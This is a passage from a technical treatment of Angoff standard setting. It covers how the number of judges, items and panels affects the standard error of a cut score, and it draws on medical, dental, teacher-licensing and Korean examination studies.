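Some of the disagreement over panel size comes from differences in the judges and tests studied, but much of it comes from the criteria researchers used. Some required a minimum reliability coefficient, others a maximum standard error. Organisers can also choose a panel size by its effect on pass rates.

At the medical school, five of the 73 students had between 78 and 81 correct answers, so moving the cut by one item near the pass mark changes the results of about 1.25 students. With five judges, the standard error of 4.0 items corresponds to about five students, compared with two or three students when there are 20 judges.

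Large shifts in the cut become much rarer as the panel grows. If the average cut across all eligible judges equals the one this panel set, a new panel of five judges would have about a 14% chance of setting a cut at least 3.5 points higher, enough to fail those five students. The chance falls to about 6.5% with ten judges and 1.6% with 20.

The table below applies several criteria to the variance components of the same ten judges.

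| Criterion | Judges needed |
|---|---|
| G of at least 0.70 | 9 |
| Standard error below half the SEM | 11 |
| Standard error below 2 points | 14 |
| G of at least 0.80 | 15 |
| Standard error worth at most two students' results | 31 |
| Standard error below 1 point | 55 |
| Error within one item with 95% probability | about 300 |

The two rows for G are the least useful, because G leaves out differences in judges' severity. The strictest criterion, an error within one item with 95% probability, comes from a study cited by Shulruf and colleagues. That study concluded that meeting it would take at least 87 judges selected at random from a large pool. The medical school would need more than three times as many, presumably because its judges' cuts differ by more items.

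A recommendation such as "10 to 15 judges" is incomplete without a target for the error in the cut score. Organisers can first decide how many items the cut score may shift, or how many examinees' results may change, because of the choice of judges. They can then calculate the number of judges they need from the variance components of an earlier panel.

### The half-SEM rule

The rule that the standard error of the cut should be below half the SEM makes the number of judges needed depend on the test's precision. Kaftandjieva takes this rule from Cohen, Kane and Crooks (1999). Jaeger (1991) similarly recommended enough judges to make the standard error small compared with the SEM, but didn't set a fixed fraction.

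Solving the rule for the number of judges gives:

judges needed > (2 × standard deviation of the judges' cuts ÷ SEM)²

On the medical examination, the students' scores had a standard deviation of 15.0 points and a reliability of 0.91, which gives a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 4.5 points. The judges' cuts had a standard deviation of 7.37 points. To keep the standard error of the average cut to at most half the SEM, the school needed (2 × 7.37 ÷ 4.5)² = 10.7, or 11 judges, but it had 10.

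Kaftandjieva's language test easily met the rule with 15 judges. The formula gives a minimum of (2 × 5.6 ÷ 8.7)², or 1.7, so two judges would also have been enough. But the individual judges' cuts ran from 80 to 96, so a panel of two could have set the cut score anywhere from 80.5 to 96, depending on which two attended.

Kaftandjieva warns that an imprecise test makes the rule easy to meet. If the medical examination's reliability had been 0.75 and everything else the same, the SEM would have been 7.5 points and four judges would have been enough. With a reliability of 0.96, the SEM would have been 3 points and the school would have needed 25 judges.

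Organisers therefore need to check the test's reliability separately. Kaftandjieva gives a minimum reliability of 0.61 for separating examinees into two levels, such as pass and fail. This minimum is low, and a medical examination that just met it would need three judges under the half-SEM rule. A limit in points or in students' results avoids the problem because it does not become looser when the test is less reliable.

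### How well a small panel can estimate its own error

These calculations all treat the standard deviation of the judges' cuts as known, but organisers estimate it from the few judges they have, and a small panel gives a poor estimate. The second column of the table below shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one, assuming the judges' cuts follow a normal distribution. The third column shows the 95% margin of error around the cut score for a panel whose observed standard deviation is 7.37 points.

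| Judges | True standard deviation ÷ observed | Margin around the cut, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | ±18.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | ±9.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | ±5.3 |
| 15 | 0.7 to 1.6 | ±4.1 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | ±3.5 |

With five judges, the true standard deviation could be almost three times what the panel observed, or little more than half of it. The margins use Student's t distribution, which allows for this uncertainty and which MacCann and Stanley consider appropriate for small panels of independent judges. The margin is about two standard errors for a large panel, 2.8 for five judges and 4.3 for three.

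Kassab and colleagues list each faculty judge's average rating, so we can calculate what smaller panels from the same group would have reported. A panel of judges 2 to 6, whose average ratings were 68.6, 64.9, 63.1, 67.8 and 64.0, would have set a cut score of 65.7 with a standard error of 1.1 points. Judges 1, 4, 8, 9 and 10 would have set one of 71.9 with a standard error of 4.5. Based on all ten judges, the estimated standard error for a panel of five is 3.3, so the first panel would have greatly understated its error and the second would have somewhat overstated it.

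The overconfident panel is more worrying because its own data would not reveal the problem. A small panel may agree closely just because its members happen to be alike. The ten judges could have formed 252 panels of five, and 21 of those contain none of the three strictest judges. All 21 would have satisfied the half-SEM rule, which the full panel narrowly failed, but each would have set a cut at least 2.7 points below the full panel's.

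The simulated panels showed a similarly weak connection between agreement and accuracy. Shulruf and colleagues found that, among panels with the same numbers of judges and items, the spread within a panel explained only 5.1% of the variance in how far its cut was from the true one.

The same uncertainty affects the decision study. The ten faculty judges' cuts had a standard deviation of 7.37 points, but the 95% interval for the true value runs from 5.1 to 13.5. The half-SEM rule could require from 6 to 36 judges on this examination, and 11 is only the best single estimate. A school that sets cuts every year can improve the estimate by combining the variances from several panels, much as Fowell and colleagues averaged them across papers of the same type. This works best when the panels are drawn from the same group of judges and receive the same training.

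### Reporting the error

According to Kaftandjieva, Reckase found in 2000 that few standard-setting studies reported the standard error of the cut. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the leading professional rules on the subject, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*.

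The 1999 edition calls for an estimate of how much the cut would vary in a replication and clear documentation of how the organisers established it. When a test's validity rests partly on expert judgments, the report should give the level of agreement and state whether the judges decided independently. If they exchanged information, it should also describe how they may have influenced one another. The report should also give the SEM near each cut score. None of the 1999 standards that Kaftandjieva lists sets a minimum number of judges or a maximum error for the cut.

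The 2014 edition of the *Standards* replaced the 1999 edition, and the three organisations made it free to read in 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. A joint committee is now revising it, and the organisations announced the committee's members in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).

A standard error is hard to check on its own. If the report also lists each judge's cut score from before any discussion, readers can recalculate the error, see whether one or two judges caused most of it, and estimate how many judges the next panel needs.

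## How many items a stable cut needs

Doubling the medical school's examination from 120 to 240 items would have lowered the standard error of its cut by only 0.02 points. That calculation assumed the cut applies only to the items the judges rated. Extra items help more when the cut must also apply to items the judges never saw.

### Fixed and sampled items

If a school's judges rate every question on an examination and the school uses the cut only for that examination, it can treat the items as fixed. Repeating the standard setting would involve the same questions, so item variance adds no error.

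Many organisations instead draw their tests from a bank of questions. Coscarelli, Barrett and colleagues point out that when a computer assembles many different tests from one bank, each version could in theory need its own cut score, because each item has its own Angoff rating. If an organisation has judges rate only some of the bank and applies the resulting percentage to every version, the rated items are a sample. A sample with too many hard items produces a cut that is too low for the rest of the bank. The squared standard error then has an extra term:

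added error variance = item variance ÷ number of items

The table shows both cases for ten judges with the variance components of the medical school's faculty panel.

| Items rated | Standard error, items fixed | Standard error, items sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 30 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 120 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 240 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

With an unlimited number of items, both columns would fall to 2.29 points, the error from ten judges' differences in severity alone. Getting within 10% of that minimum takes 19 fixed items or 73 sampled ones. A panel of 20 judges would need 126 sampled items to get within 10% of its own minimum, which is lower.

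More judges can't make up for a small sample of items. If the ten sampled items happen to be hard, every judge rates the same hard items. With ten items, the cut score would have a standard error of 2.4 points even with an unlimited number of judges. The same kind of limit applies to AI evaluations with only a few long tasks.

The sampled column gives the typical distance between a short test's cut and the cut for the whole bank. The cuts for two short tests can differ by more than this, because each test has its own mix of items. If the same ten judges rated two random 30-item tests with the same severity, the two cuts would typically differ by 2.3 points.

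### When differences between items count as error

Counting all of the item variance as error can overstate the error in the cut, because the cut should be lower on a test that borderline examinees find harder. Clauser and colleagues therefore ask how much of it belongs in the error. Differences between items add error to the cut only where the judges' average ratings depart from the items' real difficulties.

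Clauser and colleagues estimated this share once with the ratings kept as probabilities and once with item response theory, a family of models that place examinees' ability and items' difficulty on a common scale called theta. In the simplest of these models, an examinee has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its difficulty equals their ability, and a 73% chance when the item is one unit easier.

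A rating of 0.50 on an item of difficulty 1 implies a borderline ability of 1, and so does a rating of 0.73 on an item of difficulty 0, even though the ratings are 23 percentage points apart. A rating of 0.50 on the easier item would imply an ability of 0, and averaging that estimate with the others would lower the standard. Once the panel's cut is on the theta scale, organisers can work out the matching score on any other test whose item difficulties they know.

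The two analyses gave somewhat different results, but Clauser and colleagues concluded from both that ignoring the item variance is inappropriate. When the items are fixed, a mismatch between the judges' ratings and the item difficulties is a constant bias, which the standard error does not include.

The medical school's data allow a rough estimate of how much known item difficulties can help. The faculty's average ratings correlated at about 0.51 with the students' results, after correction for disagreement among the judges, so the observed difficulties account for about a quarter of the item variance (0.51² = 0.26). If the school knew the difficulty of every item in a larger bank, it could use this relationship to adjust the cut for an unusually hard or easy sample. The other three quarters of the item variance would remain as error. The standard error would fall from 2.8 to 2.7 points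 with 30 items, and from 3.6 to 3.4 with ten.

Even if judges' ratings correlate highly with item difficulty, a cut may not transfer correctly from one set of items to another, because the judges may spread their ratings too narrowly. Suppose borderline examinees answer 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones correctly, but the judges predict 70% and 50%. The judges have ranked the items correctly, yet a cut based only on easy items would be 20 percentage points too low, and one based only on hard items 20 points too high.

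### Studies of rating only part of a test

Rating hundreds of items tires judges and can take days, so researchers have studied whether a panel could rate a subset and apply the result to the whole test. The unrated items are then a limited set, which makes the error smaller than for a large bank:

added error variance = item variance × (1 ÷ items rated − 1 ÷ items on the test)

If the medical school's ten judges had rated a random 60 of the 120 items, the standard error would have been 2.47 points instead of 2.33. Halving the number of items would have reduced precision about as much as losing one judge. Kannan, Sgammato and colleagues (2015) also applied generalizability theory to the question of how many items are needed in *Evaluating the Consistency of Angoff-Based Cut Scores Using Subsets of Items*.

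*The Use of Subsets of Test Questions in an Angoff Standard-Setting Method* (Ferdous and Plake, 2005) suggests that half the items may be enough. A 2003 conference version describes the three data sets behind this suggestion. Two came from a medical certification programme, with ten judges each, and one came from a certification for financial analysts, with 33 judges.

Smith (2011), in *Using Stratified Item Selection to Reduce the Number of Items Rated*, reached a similar figure with 30 tests. Smith chose subsets that matched each test in content, difficulty and discrimination (how well an item separates strong from weak examinees). Half the items gave a cut within one standard error of the full test's cut, and 70% of the items gave one within a percentage point. Hess, Guille and colleagues (2008) used software to assemble matching subsets of three medical certification examinations, each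 with about 200 items, and also judged the approach feasible.

Kara and Cetin (2020), in *Comparison of Passing Scores Determined by The Angoff Method*, measured how much the cut varies between subsets of items. In Turkey, 28 judges rated 40 mathematics items from two national placement tests and set a cut of 45.1%, with a standard error of 2.58 points. Kara and Cetin then drew 1,000 subsets of each size from these ratings, either at random or with the same proportion of items from each content area as the full test.

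| Items drawn | Standard deviation of the cuts, random subsets | Random subsets within 2.58 points of the full cut | Content-matched subsets within 2.58 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.47 points | 70.1% | 78.9% |
| 16 | 1.96 | 81.3% | 86.8% |
| 20 | 1.51 | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| 28 | 1.02 | 98.6% | 99.9% |

Kara and Cetin required 95% of the subsets to fall within one standard error of the full cut. Subsets with half the items met this criterion if they matched the test's content, and completely random subsets met it with 70% of the items. The criterion is lenient because these judges disagreed widely. Their individual cuts had a standard deviation of almost 14 points, and a panel in closer agreement would have had a smaller standard error and needed more items to meet the criterion. It is more informative to add the two sources of error, which gives a total standard error of about 3.0 points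 with a random half of the items, instead of 2.6.

A fixed percentage is also a poor rule, because the error depends mainly on the number of items. The average ratings of the Turkish items had a standard deviation of about ten points. With the same spread, the cut from a random half of a 20-item test would typically differ from the full-test cut by 2.2 points, and the cut from a random half of a 300-item test by 0.6. Smith found that test length did not significantly predict how well a subset reproduced the full-test cut, but the study's 30 tests may have been too few to show the effect, especially if their lengths were similar.

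Park, Yim and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts*, tested much smaller fractions of a longer test, the 360-item Korean medical licensing examination of 2017. Fifteen medical professors rated every item, and Park and colleagues divided the items into four quarters matched on specialty, discrimination and difficulty. The quarters' cuts were 62.5%, 63.1%, 64.3% and 64.2%, compared with 63.5% for the whole examination. Each was within about one percentage point of the full cut, but the lowest and highest differed by 1.8 points, or six to seven items on the full test.

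Park and colleagues also reported that judges agreed more when they rated fewer items. If they agreed more because they were less tired, that would be an advantage of using subsets. But the shorter sets came from the 2018 and 2019 examinations, and a different half of the panel rated each year, so the comparison is weak evidence about fatigue.

### A panel that saw only half the items

Drawing subsets from existing ratings assumes that judges would rate an item the same way if they had not seen the rest of the test. Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow (2010), in *Recommending cut scores with a subset of items*, tested this with two panels for Canada's 300-item dental licensing examination. A panel of 18 judges rated every item, and a panel of 17 rated a random 150. The judges said only whether a borderline candidate would answer each item correctly. Both panels then saw candidates' results and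 rated the items again.

The full panel's final cut was 214.1 out of 300. The subset panel's cut, doubled to fit the same scale, was 204.4. The higher cut would have failed 10.5% of candidates and the lower one 5.6%. Buckendahl and colleagues concluded that organisers should be cautious about using subsets of items. They added that in dental licensing, where wrongly passing a candidate can endanger patients, a cut based on half the items might be less credible if someone challenged it.

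The gap of 9.7 points is weaker evidence against using subsets of items than it appears. The random half was slightly harder than the whole test, since real candidates' average score on the half, when doubled, was about three points below their average on the whole test. Adjusting for this leaves a gap of less than seven points. The standard error of the difference between the two panels' means is about 5.6 points, so having different judges could easily have produced a gap of that size even if both panels had rated all 300 items.

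Buckendahl and colleagues tried to check whether the panels were equally strict by having both use the Bookmark method on the full test. In this method, judges go through the items from easiest to hardest and mark the point where a borderline candidate's chance of success falls too low. The subset panel's mean cut was two points higher than the full panel's, but its median was five points lower, so the check did not show whether the items or the judges caused the gap. Buckendahl and colleagues suggest having each panel set a cut both ways, in different orders, which would help to separate the two effects.

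### Grouping items of similar difficulty

Organisers can also make a long test easier to rate by grouping items of similar difficulty. In Taiwan, 12 judges rated 101 items from a national mathematics test for fourth-graders and set cuts for basic, proficient and advanced performance. Six randomly chosen judges received the items grouped by difficulty, and the other six received them ungrouped. All 12 completed three rounds, with discussion and information about students' results between rounds.

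The analysis used multivariate generalizability theory, which estimates separate variance components for each content area. It treated the five content areas as fixed and the items within them as a sample. After the third round, the standard errors for the three cuts were 1.3, 1.8 and 1.6 percentage points with grouping, and about 1.7 for each cut without it. Grouping coincided with a smaller error for two of the cuts.

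Most of the apparent benefit of grouping items came from a smaller item variance. This is an improvement only if the variance fell because the ratings matched the items' real difficulties more closely. If grouping led judges to rate easy and hard items more alike than they should, the item variance would fall, but the cut would become less suitable for other tests. At the proficient and advanced levels, the judges who saw grouped items also differed more from one another in severity than the other judges did.

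Test length mattered more in the Taiwanese study than at the medical school. Halving the number of items would have raised the standard errors by about half a point, and adding items improved precision more than adding judges did. The Taiwanese analysis counted item variance as error, and by the third round this variance was larger than the variance between judges. The medical school's faculty never discussed their ratings, and their differences in severity remained large.

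### Dividing the items among judges

Organisers can give different judges different parts of the test, so that each judge rates fewer items but every item is still rated. The table compares this with having all judges rate the same random subset. It uses the faculty panel's variance components and takes all 120 items as the target.

| Design for ten judges | Items per judge | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
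| Everyone rates the full test | 120 | 2.33 points |
| Two groups of five each rate a different half | 60 | 2.37 |
| Everyone rates the same random half | 60 | 2.47 |
| Each judge rates a different 12 items | 12 | 2.65 |
| Everyone rates the same random 12 items | 12 | 3.38 |

If each of the ten judges rated a different 12 items, the panel would produce a tenth of the ratings, but the standard error would rise by only 14%. The increase is small because the design covers every item and still averages over all ten judges' severities. The design assumes that organisers divide the items among the judges at random.

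This saving makes the ratings harder to analyse, because when only one judge rates each item, the analyst cannot separate item variance from interaction variance. A low rating may mean that the item is hard for borderline examinees or that this judge has an unusual opinion of it. The analyst can still estimate the judge variance, but can't predict how much a second judge per item would help.

If the cut applies only to the 120 items, dividing the standard deviation of the judges' cuts by √10 also overstates the error for this design, giving 2.74 points instead of 2.65. The judges' cuts differ partly because some judges received harder items, and the formula includes this variation in the error even though the panel covered the whole test.

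When two groups of five judges each rate half the test, every item has several ratings, so the analyst can separate all three components within each group. But a higher average for one half doesn't show that its items are easier, because with the faculty panel's judge variance, two random groups of five would typically differ by 4.6 points in severity alone.

The Korean study has a similar ambiguity. Apart from one judge who rated everything, different professors rated the 2018 and 2019 items. The cuts were 62.0% and 65.1%, and the 2019 cut could be higher because the items were easier, the judges were stricter, or both. Items rated by every judge can resolve this, and all 15 professors had also rated the 2017 examination. Comparing the two groups' average ratings on it would show how much they differ in severity.

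Some judges leave items unrated because they do not know the subject. Forcing them to rate every item can bias the cut, since they tend to mistake unfamiliar material for difficult material and rate it too low. But if they skip items, a plain average combines ratings from judges who rated different items. The dissertation *Examination of the Application of Item Response Theory* (2013) studied a version of the Angoff method that uses item response theory and lets judges skip unfamiliar items. This version removed the systematic error caused by forced ratings, but its cuts were no more reliable than those of the ordinary method.

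### When a subset must match the full test

If organisers apply a subset's percentage directly to the full test, the subset needs the same mix of content and difficulty as the test, particularly when the subset is small. Random selection achieves this only on average. In the Turkish study, matching the content of 20-item subsets reduced the standard deviation of the cuts from 1.51 to 1.37 points, about as much as adding two random items. Matching on difficulty reduced it to 1.43, and matching on both to 1.44. With only 20 items, the number needed from each of 13 combinations of content and difficulty often has to be rounded, which may explain why matching on both did no better.

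If organisers know how difficult every item is, they can adjust the cut instead of choosing a subset that is as difficult as the full test. The subset's content still has to match the full test's, because judges also consider how important an item is. Coscarelli and colleagues give the example of landing a plane in wind shear, a difficult task that every pilot must be able to do. A subset that leaves out such items could produce too low a cut for the full test, even if its average difficulty is right.

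## Whether another panel or another day gives the same cut

The standard errors so far come from differences among judges who sat in one session, so they leave out anything that moved all the judges in the same direction. Judges who train together hear the same examples, agree on one description of the borderline examinee and work under the same leader. If that description is slightly too generous, every judge's cut will be too low, but the spread of their cuts will not show it.

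### Adding the panel to the formula

To include this shared error, the model of a rating needs a panel effect, which is the same for every judge in a session. The panel variance is the variance of this effect across all the panels the organisers could have convened. Adding judges to a panel does not reduce its contribution to the error, because they all share the effect. Adding panels does:

standard error = √(panel variance ÷ panels + judge variance ÷ judges + interaction variance ÷ (judges × items))

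The number of judges here is the total across all panels. The medical school convened only one panel, so its data can't be used to estimate the panel variance. If that variance were 10 squared percentage points, even very large panels would typically set cut scores about three points above or below their common average. The table shows the standard error for this value and three others, using the variance components that Kassab and colleagues reported for the faculty judges.

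| Assumed panel variance | One panel of ten | Two panels of five | One panel of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

With a panel variance of 10, ten judges split between two separate panels are about as precise as an unlimited number in a single panel. If the school could recruit 20 judges, the standard error would be 3.6 points with a single panel and 2.8 with two panels of ten.

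The half-SEM rule seemed to require 11 judges, but no single panel, however large, could meet its limit of 2.25 points. Two panels would need about 870 judges in total, but three panels of 11 would be enough.

A new panel usually meets on a new day, has its own discussion and may have a different leader, so the panel effect combines the effects of all these changes. Isolating the effect of the day requires bringing back the same judges.

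### Experiments with several panels

Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, analysed six standard-setting exercises with three panels each. The panel effect was negligible in some exercises but made up a large part of the error variance in four of the six. They concluded that the variability within a single panel is best seen as a lower bound on the variability between repetitions.

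Three panels are too few to measure the panel variance well in any one exercise, just as three judges are too few to measure differences in severity. The true standard deviation between panels could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. An exercise that shows no panel effect may therefore just have had three panels that happened to agree. The combined result for the six exercises is more certain.

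Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025), in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, describe a more reassuring earlier study by Norcini and Shea (1992), in which four panels set consistent cuts for two medical examinations six months apart. The panels' average item ratings correlated at 0.92 to 0.97. Those correlations alone would not show that the cuts agree, because if one panel rated every item ten points higher than another, their ratings would still correlate perfectly.

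Ho and colleagues suggest that the panels may have agreed because they saw how difficult each item had been for real examinees. Judges tend to follow such figures. Ho and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which judges changed their ratings to fit performance data even when the researchers had manipulated the data. But Norcini and Shea's cuts remained consistent in a follow-up two years later, when judges had no performance data, so shared data can't be the whole explanation.

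ETS has replicated cuts on a larger scale for the Praxis tests, which many American states use to license teachers. *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series™ Tests* (Tannenbaum, 2011) describes how ETS recruits educators from several states and divides them into two panels of up to 25, which often meet in the same week. The standard error of the two panels' average cut is half the difference between their cuts, a formula Tannenbaum takes from *Estimated Standard Error of a Mean When There are only two Observations* (Brennan, 2002). This follows from the usual formula, because the standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, and dividing by √2 again gives the standard error of their mean.

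Across 16 tests, this standard error ranged from 0.43 to 2.14 points and averaged 1.29. Tannenbaum compares it with a suggested limit of 2.5 points, below which other panels should recommend comparable cuts. A single pair of panels is weak evidence that the true standard error is below the limit, because two panels can agree by luck. A pair's estimate would fall below 2.5 points 68% of the time if the true standard error were exactly 2.5, and 38% of the time if it were 5. But all 16 estimates fell below the limit, and the chance of that would be only about 0.2% if the true value were 2.5 on every test.

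These figures are for the average of two panels. For a single panel, the standard error is √2 times as large, or about 1.8 points on average. This standard error also leaves out some of the variation that a complete repetition would include, because the second panel received the first panel's description of the borderline candidate and the same researcher led both. Tannenbaum wanted to know whether other educators would reach the same cut from the same description, which is the right question if an authority gives every panel a fixed description. If each panel writes its own, the cuts would probably differ more.

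*Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments* (Tannenbaum and Kannan, 2015), a later ETS study, covered nine teacher licensing tests with two panels of 14 to 23 judges each. According to Ho and colleagues, the panels differed very little in their item ratings or their cuts, and discussion did not affect this consistency.

### Two dental panels that disagreed

Ho and colleagues' own experiment had a very different outcome. At a Malaysian university, 12 dental specialists trained together and then split into two panels of six, which the organisers matched on teaching experience, gender, ethnicity, discipline and academic rank. Both panels rated the same exam paper in three rounds, with a discussion before the third. The judges had never set a standard before and did not see students' results.

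| | Panel A's cut | Panel B's cut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 multiple-choice items | 49.3% (standard error 1.1) | 65.8% (standard error 0.8) | 16.5 points |
| 10 short-answer items | 52.0% (standard error 1.1) | 56.7% (standard error 2.2) | 4.7 points |

On the multiple-choice items, every judge in Panel B set a higher cut than every judge in Panel A. If the university had convened only one panel, it would have reported a standard error of about one point. Neither that figure nor the agreement within the panel would have revealed the difference between panels. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.87 in Panel A and 0.80 in Panel B for these items, and Ho and colleagues classify both values as good. On the short-answer items, the two panels' cuts were much closer, but Panel B's intraclass correlation was poor, at 0.47.

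Ho and colleagues describe the short-answer cuts as consistent because the difference was not statistically significant. But with six judges in each panel, a real difference of several points could easily fail to reach significance.

It is unclear why the panels diverged. They had different moderators, and Panel B's median teaching experience was 21.5 years, compared with 14 for Panel A. When both panels used the Ebel method, Panel B set a higher cut for the multiple-choice items but not for the short answers, so it was not simply stricter.

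These results allow a rough estimate of the panel variance:

panel variance = (difference between the cuts)² ÷ 2 − average squared standard error of the two cuts

This gives a panel variance of 7.9 for the short-answer items and 136 for the multiple-choice items. The assumed value of 10 is therefore plausible, but two panels can't establish it, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to 32 times the observed one. The Praxis results suggest a panel variance much smaller than 136, at least when panels are larger and share a description and a leader. An organisation that sets cuts regularly would do better to estimate its own value by combining pairs of panels from several tests.

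### Why discussion makes judges dependent

Discussion and second rounds usually bring judges closer together, but a narrower spread does not always mean a more stable cut. In the invented table from the first section, the four judges' cuts are 3.50, 2.60, 3.60 and 3.10. If each judge moves halfway towards the panel's average of 3.20, the new cuts are 3.35, 2.90, 3.40 and 3.15. Their average is still 3.20, but their standard deviation has halved, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.11 instead of 0.23. The cut is no more stable, because any other panel that moved this way would also keep its original average, and the standard error across panels would still be 0.23.

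An especially persuasive judge can move the cut. It rises to 3.40 if everyone moves halfway towards Judge C and falls to 2.90 if everyone moves halfway towards Judge B. The judges' standard deviation halves either way, so both panels would report a standard error of 0.11, although their cuts differ by 0.50.

The usual formula fails here because it assumes that the judges' errors are independent and partly cancel out, but shared errors do not cancel. With a panel variance of 10, the correlation between the errors of the medical school's judges would be only about 0.16, but their average would be no more precise than that of about four independent judges.

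Judges' ratings are no longer independent once a panel has discussed them, so two panels of 15 provide two independent cuts, not 30. Shared training also makes ratings dependent, so organisers have to train the panels separately as well if the estimate is to include the effect of training.

### The same judges on another day

In *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence of Examinees or of Judges?*, Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues (2008) tested whether a judge's severity stays the same over time. Thirteen trainee psychiatrists rated 60 items from a medical school's question bank and, six months later, a comparable set of 60 others. The judges did not receive the correct answers and had to answer each item themselves. Verheggen and colleagues measured severity as each judge's average rating for the items that judge had answered correctly.

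The average across the 13 judges changed only from 55.7% to 53.7%, but five judges moved by more than 12 points. One fell from 57.9% to 39.3%, and another rose from 56.3% to 69.3%.

Verheggen and colleagues put the variance between judges at 135 and the variance within judges across occasions at 49. Lasting differences between judges made up 74% of the total, which suggests severity is fairly stable. But much of the variance between judges comes from one very lenient judge, who averaged 27% on the first occasion and 22% on the second. Without that judge, the variances were 56 and 52, so lasting differences made up only about half of the total.

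The variances for all 13 judges also show how much it matters whether the same people return:

same judges on another day: √(49 ÷ 13) = 1.9 points

other judges on another day: √((135 + 49) ÷ 13) = 3.8 points

Bringing back the same panel would therefore have hidden the larger source of variation and made the standard look more stable than it is. The first figure is also valid only if the judges' changes are independent. If something affects all of them, such as a widely discussed exam failure between the two sessions, the average could move further.

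A single session already captures part of this day-to-day variation. If one judge is stricter than usual that day and another more lenient, their cuts differ more, which raises the judge variance and with it the standard error. Adding a separate term for these individual changes would count them twice. A single session misses only the changes that the whole panel shares, and those belong in the panel variance.

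Other evidence suggests that average cuts are fairly stable when the judges stay the same. Verheggen and colleagues report that Norcini and colleagues (1987) collected ratings of matched sets of items before, during and after a meeting and found the same average ratings each time. These averages don't show whether judges would give a particular item the same rating again.

In *Standard setting: Comparison of two methods* (George, Haque and Oyebode, 2006), seven judges in Birmingham rated a 50-item psychiatry test for medical students and set a cut of 58%. Six months later, five judges, only three of them from the first panel, rated the same items. Those three judges' ratings of single items on the two occasions correlated at 0.59 to 0.74.

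George and colleagues call this moderately good reliability and acknowledge that three judges are very few. The correlations also can't show whether the cut would have stayed the same, because a shift in a judge's overall severity doesn't affect them. Conversely, a judge can change many ratings by ten points, some up and some down, and end up with the same cut.

### Separating lasting disagreement from noise

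When judges rate the same items twice, the analyst can separate lasting disagreement from momentary noise in the judge-by-item interaction. In the invented table, Judge D gave item 4 an unexpectedly low rating of 0.40. If Judge D rates the item at about 0.40 again, the low rating probably reflects a settled opinion, but if the second rating is 0.55, the first was probably a slip or a guess.

To estimate the noise in a judge's ratings, the analyst subtracts the judge's first rating of each item from the second and calculates the standard deviation of the differences. If the judge becomes equally more or less severe on every item, all the differences shift by the same amount and the standard deviation does not change. Both ratings contain noise, so the analyst divides by √2 to get the noise in a single rating. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of ten percentage points,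 the noise in a single rating is about seven points.

The Birmingham correlations suggest how large the noise might be at the medical school. If a judge's ratings correlate at 0.59 to 0.74 over time, then 26% to 41% of the variation in that judge's ratings across items is noise. For a typical faculty judge, this variation includes the item variance and the interaction variance, which total 268. The noise would then be about 70 to 110, or between a third and a half of the interaction variance of 209.5. The rest of the interaction variance would be lasting disagreement about particular items.

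Noise of this size would barely affect the cut, adding an error of at most 0.3 points when averaged over 1,200 ratings. Having all ten judges rate every item twice would lower the standard error for a single panel only from 2.33 to 2.32 points. The cut can therefore be very stable even when judges often change their ratings of single items, as long as their overall severity does not change.

Repeated ratings are more useful for deciding what to discuss. If a judge gives an item an unusual rating twice, the judge may have noticed a flaw in the question or know something about the students that colleagues do not. An unusual rating that disappears the second time needs no discussion. Judges can provide this information by rating only part of the test again. In Plake and Impara (1996), *Intrajudge Consistency Using the Angoff Standard-Setting Method*, ten judges rated 24 items twice during an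 operational standard setting for an emergency medicine certification, which gave 240 pairs of ratings.

The time between two ratings affects what a difference between them means. Judges who rate an item twice in one session may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. After six months they are less likely to remember, but they may have taught more students and changed their minds for good reasons, and the calculation would count that change as noise.

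## Measuring whether one judge's ratings are consistent

Intrajudge consistency is the degree to which one judge's ratings of different items imply the same borderline examinee. Judge D in the invented table rated item 4 at 0.40 and item 5 at 0.50. If real examinees find item 5 much harder than item 4, no single borderline examinee could have both success rates, and Judge D is inconsistent even if the item 4 rating is 0.40 on every occasion. Plake and Impara use "intrajudge consistency" to mean the agreement between a judge's two ratings of the same item.

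Consistency in this sense matters even to people who doubt that a true cut score exists. DeMauro and Powers (1993), in *Logical Consistency of the Angoff Method of Standard Setting*, suggest that it is one of the few minimum requirements almost everyone could agree on. They checked ratings for a school psychology test using a method that the measurement specialist Michael Kane had proposed.

### From a rating to an ability

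To check a judge's ratings against each other, an analyst needs to know how hard the items are for real examinees. In item response theory, an item response curve gives the probability of a correct answer at every level of ability. For multiple-choice items, analysts often use the three-parameter model:

probability = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the curve rises, and c is the success rate of very weak examinees, who mostly guess. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, or 0.625 for a four-option item with c at 0.25. Setting a to 1 and c to 0 gives the Rasch model, the simplest of these models, in which the probability at that point is 0.50.

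MacCann and Stanley think these models fit naturally with many standard-setting procedures, because both assume a continuum of achievement and define mastery of an item as a probability.

Suppose a Rasch analysis of examinees' answers gives the five invented items difficulties of −2.20, −0.85, −0.41, 0 and 0.85. Each rating then corresponds to the ability at which an examinee would have that probability of answering the item correctly. Judge D's rating of 0.40 for item 4 corresponds to an ability of −0.41, and the rating of 0.50 for item 5 corresponds to 0.85. Someone with an ability of −0.41 would answer item 5 correctly only 22% of the time, less than half the 50% Judge D expects.

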